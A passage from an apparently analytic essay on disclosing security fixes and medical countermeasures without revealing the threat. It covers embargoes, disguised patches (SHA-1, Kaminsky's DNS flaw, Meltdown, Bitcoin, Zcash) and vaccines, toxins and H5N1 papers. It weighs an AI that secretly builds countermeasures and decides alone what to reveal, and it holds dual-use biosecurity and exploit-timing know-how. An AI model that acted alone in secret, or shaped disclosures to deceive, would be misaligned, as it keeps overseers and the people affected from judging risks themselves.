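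Fastly complains that "another vendor", which it doesn't name, sent out a blanket mitigation before disclosure. Cloudflare fits that description. DonanımHaber reports that Cloudflare switched on its rules for both free and paying customers about nine hours before the announcement, as part of coordinated work with the PHP Foundation, OpenAI and Wiz. Cloudflare treated the rules as temporary protection until customers could update. It also saw attackers changing their requests to get past the rules.

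That last observation supports both sides. Attackers did probe the rules, as Fastly feared, but they were also attacking sites that would otherwise have had no protection. Counting back from 14:00 puts the release of the rules at about 05:00, an hour after Fastly saw its first attack tool. Fastly's objection would be stronger if nobody outside the embargo had known about the flaw by then. The two companies are also competitors, and Fastly sells a PHP2Shell rule that customers must switch on themselves.

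The agreed plan can also include early protection. CyberScoop reports that Vercel, which is closely involved with React, and many other affected providers added defences to their platforms before the React2Shell announcement. When attackers started scanning hours after the announcement, customers of those providers already had some protection.

Chainguard's case is harder to defend because it released the fix itself. Lorenc said it did so because the flaw had been very easy to find and exploit, a lot about the coming fix was already public, and several security vendors had reported attacks in the wild. He said that disclosure guidelines allow an early release in those circumstances, and that anyone could use the new builds, not only customers. Adermann replied that the vendors had reported only people probing and trying to exploit the flaw. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that somebody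 is always probing, so an embargo that ended whenever someone probed would be worthless.

Amazon's honeypot record suggests that an attacker was active earlier than most people in the embargo realised. But it shows only an attempt, so it doesn't settle how much evidence should end an embargo. Lorenc later called this a "grey area" in an interview with POLITICO, according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*.

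The inequality from the first section shows why releasing a patch early to a few users is harder to justify than releasing a filter that protects many. Suppose that Chainguard's builds protected 1 per cent of PHP servers completely. Releasing them early then reduced total expected harm only if it multiplied the attackers' chance of getting the exploit by less than about 1.01. If Cloudflare's rules stopped 90 per cent of attacks on a fifth of all servers, the limit was about 1.22. These figures are invented, but the difference in scale is probably real. A company that considers only its own customers will reach a different answer, because they get all the protection while other people bear most of the risk. Akamai, which also sells web security, makes a similar complaint about firms that use early access as a marketing asset.

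### Releasing everywhere at once

A simultaneous release avoids this conflict by giving every distributor the fix at the same moment, but it requires many people to keep a secret. If each of 100 organisations has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent. With ten organisations, it is just under 10 per cent, but users of the excluded organisations have no fix when the details become public.

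Even a short embargo can fail without anyone inside breaking it. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for a pair of flaws known as Dirty Frag, which could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Within hours, outsiders who had independently discovered the same kind of flaw published their findings. The Decoder reports that no distributor had a patch ready and that Microsoft confirmed active exploitation within 24 hours. Kim had also submitted patches publicly, which an embargo on the explanation could not hide.

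Administrators who had applied the recommended stopgap for Copy Fail, a similar Linux flaw from the week before, were not protected against Dirty Frag. The stopgap switched off one component of the system, which Dirty Frag didn't use. It countered one specific flaw, but the problem turned out to affect a whole class.

A simultaneous release also doesn't make anyone install the fix. Four weeks after PHP2Shell, despite government warnings and worldwide news coverage, more than half of some 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys cited by Cybernews. Many owners couldn't simply update. Tom's Hardware reports that 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. PHP published minimal fixes for some of those versions, but only as source code that administrators had to build themselves.

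### Updating automatically

Automatic updates directly reduce the delay in installing fixes. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched machines install a fix every 14 days. If attackers need three days to derive an exploit, 86 per cent of machines are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts that time to 30 minutes, nearly all are. So AI makes only a modest difference to owners who were already slow to install fixes.

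Suppose that automatic updates halve the number of unpatched machines every 12 hours. Fewer than 2 per cent are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready if attackers need three days to build it, but 97 per cent are if they need only 30 minutes. Automatic updates used to patch most machines before an attack began, but they no longer do so against a fast attacker. They are still far better than patching without them, because most of the remaining exposure lasts hours rather than weeks.

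Automatic updates also have drawbacks. An update that breaks a website can hurt its owner more than an attack that might never come, and Fastly points out that some businesses reasonably put off large changes during their busiest periods. Users must also place a great deal of trust in a supplier that can change software on millions of machines overnight.

### Hiding the fix in a larger change

A company can also bury the repair among many unrelated changes, but this mainly slows people who search by hand. If a fix is one of 5,000 changed functions, someone who examines 20 a day needs up to 250 days to find it, while a program that screens 1,000 an hour needs at most five hours. Language models are well suited to this sorting. A company that doesn't publish its source code can also scramble the patch, which makes it harder to analyse, but people can still test the repaired behaviour.

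Meanwhile, the defenders pay for the camouflage. A large update takes longer to test, so careful administrators install it later.

The problem gets worse if the company also hides that the update matters for security. Many administrators install urgent fixes first and leave the rest for later. Distributors that maintain old versions of a program copy over the fixes they know are important and may skip one that looks like routine cleanup. An attacker who screens every change doesn't need the label, so an unlabelled fix can inform attackers without reaching defenders. Giving the fix a false but innocent explanation has the same drawback. Many servers stayed unpatched after the PHP emergency, and a fix that nobody called urgent would probably not have been installed more widely.

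The company can instead announce that a fix is urgent without saying what it repairs, as PHP did on the evening of 20 October. Defenders can still act on so little information. The European Union's computer emergency team advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to consider taking internet-facing applications off public networks until a fix arrived, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution while staff applied updates. Disconnecting a server is a general countermeasure, but few organisations can do it for long. Attackers also learn from the announcement which program to search. By Lorenc's account that was all Chainguard needed, so the safest notice comes only hours before the fix.

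## How long have deliberately disguised fixes kept their secret?

Several times since the 1970s, people have publicly released a fix while deliberately hiding the reason for it. Some of those secrets lasted for years, and one lasted less than three days. These cases are natural experiments in asymmetric disclosure, because outsiders had the fix and could try to work out the attack from it. One outsider may work out the secret before it becomes common knowledge, and defenders usually notice only when everybody knows.

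### Fixes that didn't point at the flaw

In 1993 the US government published the Secure Hash Algorithm, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. The algorithm turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and it is secure only if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. In 1995 the government replaced it with SHA-1, which added one operation to the step that expands each block of the file. The NSA said the change corrected a flaw but did not say what the flaw was.

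Anyone could see exactly what had changed between the two versions, but explaining the change took difficult mathematics, and outsiders needed about three years to publish a reason for it. In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux described an attack that worked on the original version, by then known as SHA-0, but not on SHA-1. It would find two files with the same hash in about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly 500,000 times fewer than trying files at random. The NSA never published its own attack, so Chabaud and Joux may have found a different one.

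Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, tried to get similar protection on purpose. Early in 2008 he found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numeric addresses. A DNS server that asks for an address accepts the first reply carrying the right transaction ID, one of 65,536 possible values. Attackers could send forged replies with guessed IDs, but after a failure they normally had to wait, often for a day, until the server asked again. Kaminsky found a way to make it ask again immediately, as often as he liked. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), some of his test attacks succeeded in ten seconds.

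Engineers from the main suppliers met in secret at Microsoft that March and settled on a stopgap, partly because it would mask the exact nature of the flaw. Servers would send each question from a randomly chosen port, a second number that a forged reply had to match. Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, puts the new odds against a forger at between about 164 million and 2.1 billion to one. The patch made each guess less likely to succeed but didn't change the trick that gave attackers unlimited guesses, so nobody could find the trick by reading the patch. Schneier on Security's *The DNS Vulnerability* points out that the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had chosen port randomization years earlier without knowing of this attack.

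The indirect fix was also incomplete. *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) describes a programmer who could still defeat a patched server in under ten hours over a fast local network.

More than 80 suppliers released the patch together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public before his conference talk on 6 August. Securosis' *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS* (2008) said that the patches would make the flaw extremely hard to find, but that it would probably become public within weeks. A day later Lloyd (2008), in *Re: Kaminsky finds DNS exploit*, went through the changes in one DNS program and wondered whether they were "a smokescreen of sorts" for something else. Pieter de Boer, another researcher, found the flaw 51 hours after the announcement. Claburn (2008), in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*, reports that his discovery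 stayed private until August.

The details stayed secret from the public until 21 July, when the German researcher Halvar Flake posted a guess. Flake (2008), in *DNS Speculation*, says he had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text on DNS, and calls the guess "almost certainly wrong". But it was close enough that a researcher who already knew the details confirmed it online, then quickly withdrew the confirmation. Attack code was out by 23 July, according to CircleID.

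Secrecy may have helped to cause the leak. Administrators complained that they couldn't evaluate a disruptive patch without knowing what it was for, and some experts suspected a publicity stunt. Kaminsky therefore made his case privately to two prominent sceptics, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, and convinced both. The explanation that confirmed Flake's guess appeared on the website of Ptacek's employer. The suppliers seem to have kept the secret for much longer, through the 14 weeks before the patch. CERT (2008), which coordinated the release, contacted roughly 150 of them, though its first messages gave no details.

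Flake also objected to the request for silence. He argued that if an average specialist needed four days to find the flaw, a clever criminal might need one, and that defenders would keep believing they had thirty days as long as nobody guessed in public. De Boer's 51 hours support his argument. The delay still helped a lot of people. Among servers tested on Kaminsky's website, the vulnerable share fell from 85 per cent on 8 and 9 July to just over half on 25 July. Kaminsky wrote in his slides that he had tried, but that the idea of a bug that can't be reverse engineered was "officially discredited".

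### Too urgent and too expensive

The companies that prepared for Meltdown had a better pretext. Meltdown is a flaw in processors that lets an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Jann Horn of Google reported it to Intel and other chip makers on 1 June 2017. Researchers in Graz, Austria, had already written a patch called KAISER against a weaker attack, which reveals only where the kernel is in memory. KAISER was also a good defence against Meltdown. Companies could work on it openly, and its published purpose was genuine.

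The Linux version appeared at the end of October. In December, Corbet (2017) observed in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* that developers would ordinarily debate such a fundamental change for years, but were merging parts of it at a stage reserved for important fixes, even though it slowed computers by about 5 per cent. He wrote that it had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

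The Graz team that developed KAISER had become suspicious before that. Taipei Times (2018) reports that Amazon wanted every Linux user to have the patch, although in Amazon's own tests it had increased the time for some operations by about 400 per cent. That slowdown was far too large to accept just to stop the weaker attack, which threatened few users. Some developers also left out the usual reasons for their changes. The team concluded that the companies were hiding a much more powerful attack, and on 3 December its members got Meltdown working themselves.

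Other people read the same signs with less success. python sweetness' *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018), a New Year's Day blog post by somebody who didn't usually follow security, drew on the rush to release the patches, the slowdown they caused, the comments missing from the code, and the Intel, Amazon and Google addresses on the mailing list. The post was right that a secret hardware flaw affected cloud companies, but wrong about the mechanism. Dark Reading mentions another clue, the unexplained maintenance shutdowns that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services had scheduled for early in the new year. The press reported the story on 2 January, and Intel had to make its announcement the next day, before all the patches were ready.

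Researchers could also find the flaw without studying the patch. In July 2017 the researcher Anders Fogh published a failed attempt at a similar attack, and in late November an engineer at the German firm Cyberus got it to work after discussing Fogh's post with friends. In cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), Fogh argues that the flaw was "ripe" after years of research by many groups. Meltdown might have become public that winter even if the companies had disguised the fix perfectly.

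### A crash bug and a missing file

Bitcoin's developers gave a true but incomplete reason for their fix. On 17 September 2018 they received a report that a malformed transaction could crash Bitcoin software. Within three hours the developer Matt Corallo realised that the same flaw could let a miner, who adds blocks of transactions to the shared ledger, spend the same coins twice, creating bitcoins from nothing. Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) explains that the project announced only that the flaw could cause crashes, to get people to upgrade quickly, and withheld the rest to give them time to do so.

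The patch went public that evening. Just under 70 hours later, David Jaenson, who had found the inflation bug independently, reported it to the developers, and somebody described it on a public forum the same day. The patch restored a check that no transaction spent the same coin twice, so anyone who considered what would happen without that check was close to finding the bug.

At least one outsider had probably thought of the inflation risk in CVE-2018-17144 before its disclosure. *On the initial notice of CVE-2018-17144* (sickpig, 2018) says that the person who reported the crash had earlier timestamped a private note about "creating money out of thin air", but wrote in the report only that the crash seemed to prevent this. The developers knew of no attempt to exploit the flaw when they disclosed it, though Bitcoin Optech records that somebody later exploited it on Bitcoin's test network.

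The people who knew about Zcash's flaw kept it secret until they chose to reveal it. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a payment is valid without revealing the details. On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind it, found that an attacker could make false proofs and create unlimited coins without detection. According to the company, later known as Electric Coin Company, only four people knew until after the repair. Gabizon proposed an emergency change that every user would have to adopt. His colleague Sean Bowe suggested instead quietly replacing the faulty proof system as part of Sapling, a larger upgrade, and the group agreed.

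An attacker would also have needed a large file left over from the currency's setup. The company deleted the public copy and claimed to have lost it by accident.

Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018. The company disclosed the flaw on 5 February 2019, 100 days after the fix and 341 days after Gabizon's discovery. It has found no sign that anybody else knew. In November 2018 it had warned two other currencies, Horizen and Komodo, that they had a serious flaw and should switch to the newer proof system. It withheld the specifics, even when Horizen asked for them before publication. Both projects appear to have made the switch without knowing what the flaw was.

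### What separates days from years

Times in the table start at the public release of each fix. The first row is an older case, the encryption standard DES, whose designers secretly strengthened it against an attack that academics did not yet know about.

| Fix | First outsider known to have worked it out | Secret public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES (1977) | about 13 years | about 13 years | Academics rediscovered the attack |
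| SHA-1 (1995) | about 3 years | about 3 years | Academics published an attack on SHA-0 |
| DNS ports (2008) | 51 hours | 13 days | Public guess, confirmed by someone who knew |
| Linux page tables (2017) | 4 to 5 weeks | about 9 weeks | Outsiders' inferences, then the press |
| Bitcoin (2018) | about 3 days | about 3 days | Independent discovery and a forum post |
| Zcash (2018) | none known | 100 days | The company disclosed it |

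How long each secret lasted seems to depend more on how many outsiders had both a motive to look and the skill to succeed than on how many people knew in advance. Dozens of DNS suppliers kept their secret for longer than Bitcoin's handful of developers could. Kaminsky's announcement reached the *New York Times* and the BBC, and finding his flaw took no advanced mathematics. Bitcoin's patch went to programmers with money at stake. Very few people could have found the flaws in SHA-0 or Zcash, and experts had reviewed Zcash for years without noticing its flaw.

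A conspicuous change can keep a flaw secret if the flaw is hard to infer from it. The SHA-1 change was plainly visible, a single operation in a public document, yet the flaw behind it stayed secret for years longer than Bitcoin's. The DNS fix helped against any attack that relied on forged replies, and Kaminsky eventually counted at least 15 ways of running his. But researchers could tell from the fix which part of DNS to study, and that was enough for de Boer to work out the flaw.

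The Linux case suggests that a disguised fix needs a stated purpose important enough to justify the burden it imposes. KAISER did help hide the kernel's location, but nobody would have rushed a change that slowed computers into every Linux machine for that alone. Zcash users already had good reasons to install the Sapling upgrade, so the repair inside it added no surprising burden. Port randomization also imposed little burden and had other uses, but its coordinated release by 80 suppliers on one day looked odd for a precaution that Bernstein had recommended for years.

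Urgency may have been the biggest difference between Zcash and the other recent cases. The owners of DNS servers and Bitcoin software had to install the fix themselves, so the developers had to urge them to hurry, which revealed that there was something to find. Zcash's upgrade took effect across the network on a set date, so its developers didn't need to issue urgent warnings. But Zcash stayed vulnerable for almost eight months while the four insiders waited for Sapling. The six cases differ in too many ways to establish which of these factors mattered most.

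### The price of a cover story

The NSA and Kaminsky both said they were withholding something. Bitcoin's developers made a true statement they expected people to misunderstand, and Zcash's company lied.

There is a decent case for both. A full announcement would have shown attackers how to counterfeit money while most users were still exposed, and those users would probably have preferred a delay. The advice in Bitcoin's notice was also right, because the same patch fixed both bugs.

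But the notice misled people about how much they stood to lose. A shop that could tolerate a few crashes might reasonably have waited a week to upgrade, but one that knew about the inflation bug might have stopped accepting bitcoins that evening. The cover story also remained in circulation after the secret came out. CIRCL's *CVE-2018-17144* (2018), an entry from the public catalogue of software flaws, still mentioned only a crash after a revision in 2024.

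Zcash's deception went further and lasted longer. For eight months people bought a currency that somebody might have been counterfeiting undetectably, while the few who knew worked for a company that depended on its reputation. Even the company's engineers didn't know. Users of other currencies with the same flaw had even less protection. Fortune (2019) reports that the company did not privately warn the team behind one of those currencies, Bitcoin Private, which was then the subject of a scandal. Bowe said there was "no way for us to responsibly disclose" the flaw to that team. The company had calculated that warning just Horizen and Komodo would protect more than two thirds of the money at risk, and that telling more people would endanger the majority for little gain. That may well have been right, but the people who held the rest of the money had no say in the decision.

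Openness has drawbacks too. Zcash's developers seem to have acted more openly when they repaired another serious flaw in June 2026. If Value the Markets' *Prompt Response to Critical Zcash Vulnerability Prevents Losses* is right, they temporarily switched off transactions in the affected part of the currency and finished the repair about five days after the initial disclosure. The price fell by about half and then partly recovered.

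An AI held to honesty could keep silent about a flaw, but it couldn't copy the cover stories of 2018. Honesty plainly forbids Zcash's lie. It also forbids Bitcoin's notice if it rules out creating a false impression with true statements, as it should. The AI could still announce that a release repairs a serious flaw and refuse to describe the flaw until a set date, as Kaminsky did. It could also include a repair in an upgrade with real benefits of its own, as long as it didn't claim that those benefits were the only reasons for the upgrade.

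Bitcoin's developers would perhaps have lost very little protection by refusing to explain their fix instead of disguising it, since the cover story lasted only three days. Zcash would have lost more. If the company had removed the file and refused to say why, anybody who had already downloaded a copy would have had a reason to study it. An AI has more to lose from being caught, though, because it may be explaining things to millions of people at once, and one exposed cover story would give all of them grounds to doubt its other explanations.

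### Missing cases and faster readers

These durations can overstate or understate how long disguised fixes usually stay secret. The most successful ones may never become public. Outsiders know about Zcash's flaw because the company chose to describe it, and they knew to look for one in SHA-0 because the NSA admitted to a correction. The typical disguised fix may therefore go undetected for longer than the table suggests.

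On the other hand, the first known outsider to discover a flaw may not have been the first to find it. De Boer kept quiet for four weeks at Kaminsky's request, and a criminal who had found the flaw just as quickly would have had good reason never to reveal it. For secrets that did come out, the middle column therefore gives only an upper limit on the time to first discovery.

Every case in the table also predates AI-assisted code analysis. Flake needed spare evenings and de Boer needed two days, whereas Chainguard reportedly found the PHP2Shell flaw overnight. With AI, Bitcoin's 70 hours would probably shrink the most, because the patch led almost directly to the flaw. The cryptographic secrets depended on few people being able to do the mathematics. Zcash's company gave the rarity of that skill as its first reason for believing that nobody else had found the flaw, but that reason weakens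 as AI systems acquire the skill.

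## Can a vaccine or treatment be released without identifying the threat?

Many more people handle a new vaccine or drug than a software patch before it protects anyone. A company can ship a patch the day it finishes testing it, but a medicine usually also needs clinical trials, a regulator's approval, manufacturing and instructions for doctors. People at almost every stage learn something about what the medicine is for.

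### From design to public advice

A vaccine starts to reveal its target at the design stage, because it has to show the immune system part of the threat. Scientists released the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and within five days Moderna and its US government partners had begun manufacturing a vaccine. The vaccine carries instructions for a slightly altered copy of the spike, a protein on the virus's surface. A drug can reveal less. The standard antidotes for nerve agents counteract the poison's effects on the body, so they work to some extent against many nerve agents and don't identify any of them.

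More people learn what the threat is during laboratory tests, because somebody has to try the countermeasure against it or a harmless stand-in. Trials reveal it to even more people, because researchers have to tell volunteers what a study is for, and public registers list the condition it concerns. If nobody has the disease, a trial can't show that treated people catch it less often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then rely on animal studies, as it did when it approved an antitoxin for botulism in 2013, but somebody must expose the animals to the threat.

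The regulator's approval is public and states what the product treats. The manufacturer needs the exact composition to check each batch. Doctors need to know who should take the medicine and how long before exposure. They also need to know which symptoms mean it has failed, and a list of those symptoms comes close to describing what the attack does.

A discloser could avoid much of this if the medicine also had an ordinary use, much as Zcash's developers put their repair in an upgrade people already wanted. An antiviral drug approved for influenza might also stop a secret threat, and everyone involved would have a true reason to make it. But doctors would give it mostly to people with influenza. The medical AI's treatment works only if healthy people take it beforehand, and they would need a reason to take it.

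### Reading a vaccine from a used vial

Anyone with a few drops of a vaccine may be able to work out its contents. *Assemblies of putative SARS-CoV2-spike-encoding mRNA sequences* (Jeong, McCoy et al., 2021) reports genetic sequences from the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines. Researchers at Stanford obtained them using standard methods and the remnants left in vials after vaccinations.

The Moderna sequence became public when the Stanford researchers derived it from the vaccine itself. The Pfizer–BioNTech sequence was already public through documents derived from the manufacturer's communications with the World Health Organization (WHO), and the Stanford result matched it.

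Jeong and colleagues had a defensive reason for publishing. Traces of vaccine were likely to turn up in patients' samples, and laboratories that knew the sequence could avoid mistaking a vaccinated person for an infected one. If a discloser managed to keep a vaccine's contents secret, laboratories would lose that help.

The publication revealed nothing new about the COVID-19 virus, whose genome had been public for more than a year. A similar publication would matter much more for a secret virus, because a biologist could compare the protein in the vaccine with public databases and quickly find its closest known relatives. The designer could make the virus harder to identify by including proteins from several related viruses. Five equally plausible candidates would leave an attacker with about 2.3 bits of uncertainty. However, each extra component needs its own tests and may make the vaccine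 harder to produce.

### Why an antigen is not a pathogen

An attacker who has identified the antigen is still far from having the pathogen. The spike gene makes up about 13 per cent of the COVID-19 virus's genome, and the spike cannot reproduce or spread by itself. If the feature that makes a virus unusually dangerous lies elsewhere in its genome, the vaccine doesn't reveal it. The attacker would also need the skill to make a working virus, grow it without being caught or infected, and get it to other people. Jeong and colleagues revised their notes to stress that the sequence wasn't a recipe even for the vaccine, which also depends on chemical ingredients and manufacturing steps that sequencing doesn't recover.

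A vaccine still creates an idea hazard and an attention hazard, because it suggests which family of viruses to study and that somebody who knew a great deal took that family seriously. This information is of little use to most people, but it could save a well-equipped laboratory years of studying the wrong viruses.

The gap is narrower for toxins. A toxin such as botulinum is a protein rather than an organism, so its genetic sequence describes most of what makes it dangerous. The researchers who reported a supposedly new botulinum toxin in 2013 therefore withheld its sequence.

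### Botulinum "type H": what secrecy gained

The discoverers, led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health, called the toxin type H and published their papers without the sequence. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had removed details for security reasons (*Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, 2013). The journal's deputy editor said that the sequence "wouldn't be withheld forever", according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

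The discoverers probably did more damage by withholding the bacterium than by leaving the sequence out of their papers. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Government scientists wanted to check whether the national antitoxin stockpile worked against it. One official wrote to Arnon in September 2012 that he was ready to "declare defeat". No federal agency had recommended withholding the sequence.

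The alarm faded quickly once the CDC had the strain. By December 2014 its preliminary tests had shown that an existing antitoxin could neutralize the toxin, and FDA scientists who knew of those tests published the sequence. The full results followed in June 2015. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, told CIDRAP that the Californian team had used an older military antitoxin that may have been less potent, though she called this a guess. However, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that existing antitoxins neutralized this toxin between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralized reference toxins.

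The rule of waiting for a treatment before publishing the sequence worked, but the treatment already existed. If the CDC had received the strain when it first asked, it might have found this out before October 2013, and the papers need not have created an attention hazard by announcing a poison that nobody could treat.

The redaction kept the sequence from the public for about 14 months. Nobody knows whether anyone would have misused it in that time. Arnon evidently thought so. He pointed a German researcher, Andreas Rummel, towards reports about Iran, and his team deleted emails and kept the sequence off hard drives. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would be enough to make a dangerous weapon. He told NPR that even part of it would have improved diagnosis worldwide, because laboratories could not recognise a patient poisoned by this toxin.

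A reviewer for the journal had proposed delaying publication for a year or two, until countermeasures existed, and then publishing everything. Paul Keim, a former chair of the government's biosecurity advisory board, defended the journal's redaction but thought other laboratories should have received the strain earlier and the sequence in confidence. Those laboratories eventually had to work out the sequence again themselves. According to CIDRAP, Keim suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date on which the secrecy would end. Either would also address his concern that scientists might use security as an excuse to keep rivals out.

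The Californian team was wrong about whether a treatment existed, at a time when it alone held the evidence and judged the danger. An AI that built and tested its own countermeasure in secret would be in the same position.

### The H5N1 papers and the people who needed to know

In the dispute over H5N1 bird flu, the information useful for defence also revealed part of the threat. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) wanted the journals to publish the warning that the virus could adapt to mammals but leave out details that would help someone repeat the work.

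The omitted details were also meant to help defenders. Laboratories that track bird flu could look for the same mutations in wild viruses and raise an alarm if they found them. A list of mutations to watch for is a specific detector, but it also partly describes the dangerous virus. Lists of sequences for screening DNA orders have the same problem.

The board's plan therefore required somebody to send the details privately to the right people in health agencies and laboratories around the world, including in countries where the virus was endemic. No system existed for vetting these people or sharing the material securely. Export controls might also affect publication of the papers, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The WHO advised full publication. Some board members feared that foreign governments would see the United States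 as hoarding information that could protect their populations, and would become less willing to cooperate.

In March 2012 the board reversed itself after reading revised papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote for publishing Fouchier's after scientific clarifications. The majority now believed that the mutations did not produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that new field evidence had made the mutations more useful for surveillance. These, rather than the lack of a private channel, were its main stated reasons.

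The six dissenters disagreed with both judgements. They thought Fouchier's paper would help someone misuse the research in the near term, and that surveillance was too poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. CTV News reported that Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained that the meeting had been "one-sided". The members had heard how valuable the mutations would be for surveillance but had received no briefing on how well surveillance worked.

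Osterholm's complaint applies to any partial release. The discloser should count the protection that defenders can achieve with the information in practice, and a list of mutations protects nobody if the samples reach a laboratory months late. NSABB's members all agreed that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive findings, and the board expected more such findings "in the very near future". When the botulinum papers came out the following year, Arnon, the journal and the government were still improvising.

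### Novichok: when doctors don't know either

Secrecy about a threat can also leave doctors unprepared for it. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in 1992 and later published chemical structures, but Western governments continued to discourage open discussion. On 4 March 2018 two Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok in Salisbury, England.

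The first people to reach Skripal and his daughter thought the pair had overdosed on drugs, a reasonable mistake because nerve agents and opiates can both cause tiny pupils, weak breathing and coma. Specialists soon wrote a note on the symptoms of nerve agents, but sent it only to advisers and commanders for chemical incidents. Paramedics received no specific warning that the two could be confused until July, after a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, had sprayed herself with Novichok from a discarded perfume bottle. An earlier warning wouldn't have saved her, but it might have made the police quicker to believe the paramedics who suspected a nerve agent when her partner collapsed later that day.

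American hospitals were no better informed. ASPR TRACIE's *Next Generation Nerve Agents* says a federal group wrote guidance for emergency workers only after the British attacks, even though these agents differ from older ones in toxicity, persistence, difficulty of detection and how late symptoms can begin. The hospital guidelines in CHEMM's *Fourth Generation Agents* (2019) date from ten months after the Salisbury poisoning. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* reports that the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban had to ask its scientists to search the public literature and its member states to volunteer what they knew. Member states added Novichoks to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals in November 2019, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*.

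That secrecy did not keep the agent from the people who used it in Salisbury. It may have kept it from terrorists, who are a real concern, but governments could have told doctors more without revealing the chemical structure. Doctors need to know that symptoms may start late, that surfaces stay dangerous and that the usual antidotes are still worth giving. This guidance does reveal that a persistent, slow-acting nerve agent exists, which would have been a serious leak in 1980 but a small one after Mirzayanov's disclosures.

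Many ambulance service vehicles in south-west England carried an injector with two standard nerve agent antidotes before anybody in Salisbury knew which poison they would face. The injectors were a treatment for nerve agents as a class, and the ambulance service had introduced them without reference to Novichok, so secrecy about that agent had not affected their availability.

### Defences that name no pathogen

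A building's owner can install general measures without knowing of any particular threat. These include respirators, ventilation, and germicidal lamps, which inactivate germs with ultraviolet light. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so laboratories can detect a pathogen that no specific test targets. Some of these measures should work even against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that existing immunity and drugs might not stop.

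Masks and respirators work much better in laboratories than in daily life. Jianyu Lai and colleagues at the University of Maryland found in 2024 that infected volunteers breathed out 98 per cent less COVID-19 virus when they wore one type of N95 respirator. In a Norwegian trial published the same year, 8.9 per cent of people asked to wear surgical masks in public reported respiratory symptoms, compared with 12.2 per cent of people asked not to. Surgical masks fit more loosely than respirators, and many participants will not have worn them all the time. Inconsistent use would also limit the effect of any advice to the public.

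Germicidal light did less well in a randomized trial that Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues published in 2025. They installed lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes and switched them on and off in alternate periods. On the trial's main measure, infections fell by 9 per cent, which could easily have been chance. A secondary analysis of weekly counts found a more convincing fall of about 12 per cent. Residents also breathed one another's air in places without lamps, so the trial doesn't show what lamps throughout a building would achieve.

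Untargeted sequencing already helps some patients. Over seven years at the University of California, San Francisco, a test that sequences all the genetic material in spinal fluid detected 63 per cent of nervous system infections, including some that no other test had identified, according to a 2024 analysis by Patrick Benoit and colleagues. Detecting a pathogen in sewage is harder because it may be extremely dilute. If one in every billion fragments came from the pathogen, a laboratory that read a billion fragments would have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Even when sequencing detects a pathogen, somebody must still develop a treatment.

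Modestly effective measures help more when a disease is contagious. If each patient infects 1.3 others on average, a measure that prevents 30 per cent of infections lowers that average to 0.91, and the outbreak dies out. If each patient infects three others, the same measure lowers the average to 2.1. The outbreak keeps growing, but the fifth round of infection contains about 41 cases for each original one instead of 243, which gives doctors more time.

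### Should an AI prefer them?

An AI choosing between a vaccine and general measures has to weigh leakage against protection. In the inequality from the first section, a measure that reveals nothing leaves the attackers' chance of getting S at *p*. If general measures prevent a share *g* of the harm, the vaccine is the better choice only when

*q* × (1 − *e* × *u*) < *p* × (1 − *g*)

The earlier treatment removed 72 per cent of the damage. If general measures remove 30 per cent, the treatment is better unless releasing it multiplies the attackers' chance of obtaining S by more than 2.5. If general measures remove only 12 per cent, that limit rises to about 3.1. Both comparisons assume that the AI must choose between the two. If the general measures are already in place and the two work independently, the treatment is worth adding up to the original limit of about 3.6.

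This is a reason to prefer general measures when there is time to install them. An AI can recommend better ventilation in every hospital and school without revealing a particular threat, as long as it gives the same advice in ordinary years. People can also check the advice themselves by measuring how much air a system moves or how much a respirator filters. To check a treatment for an unnamed threat, they would have to rely on trials, which can show that the treatment is safe but may not show that it works.

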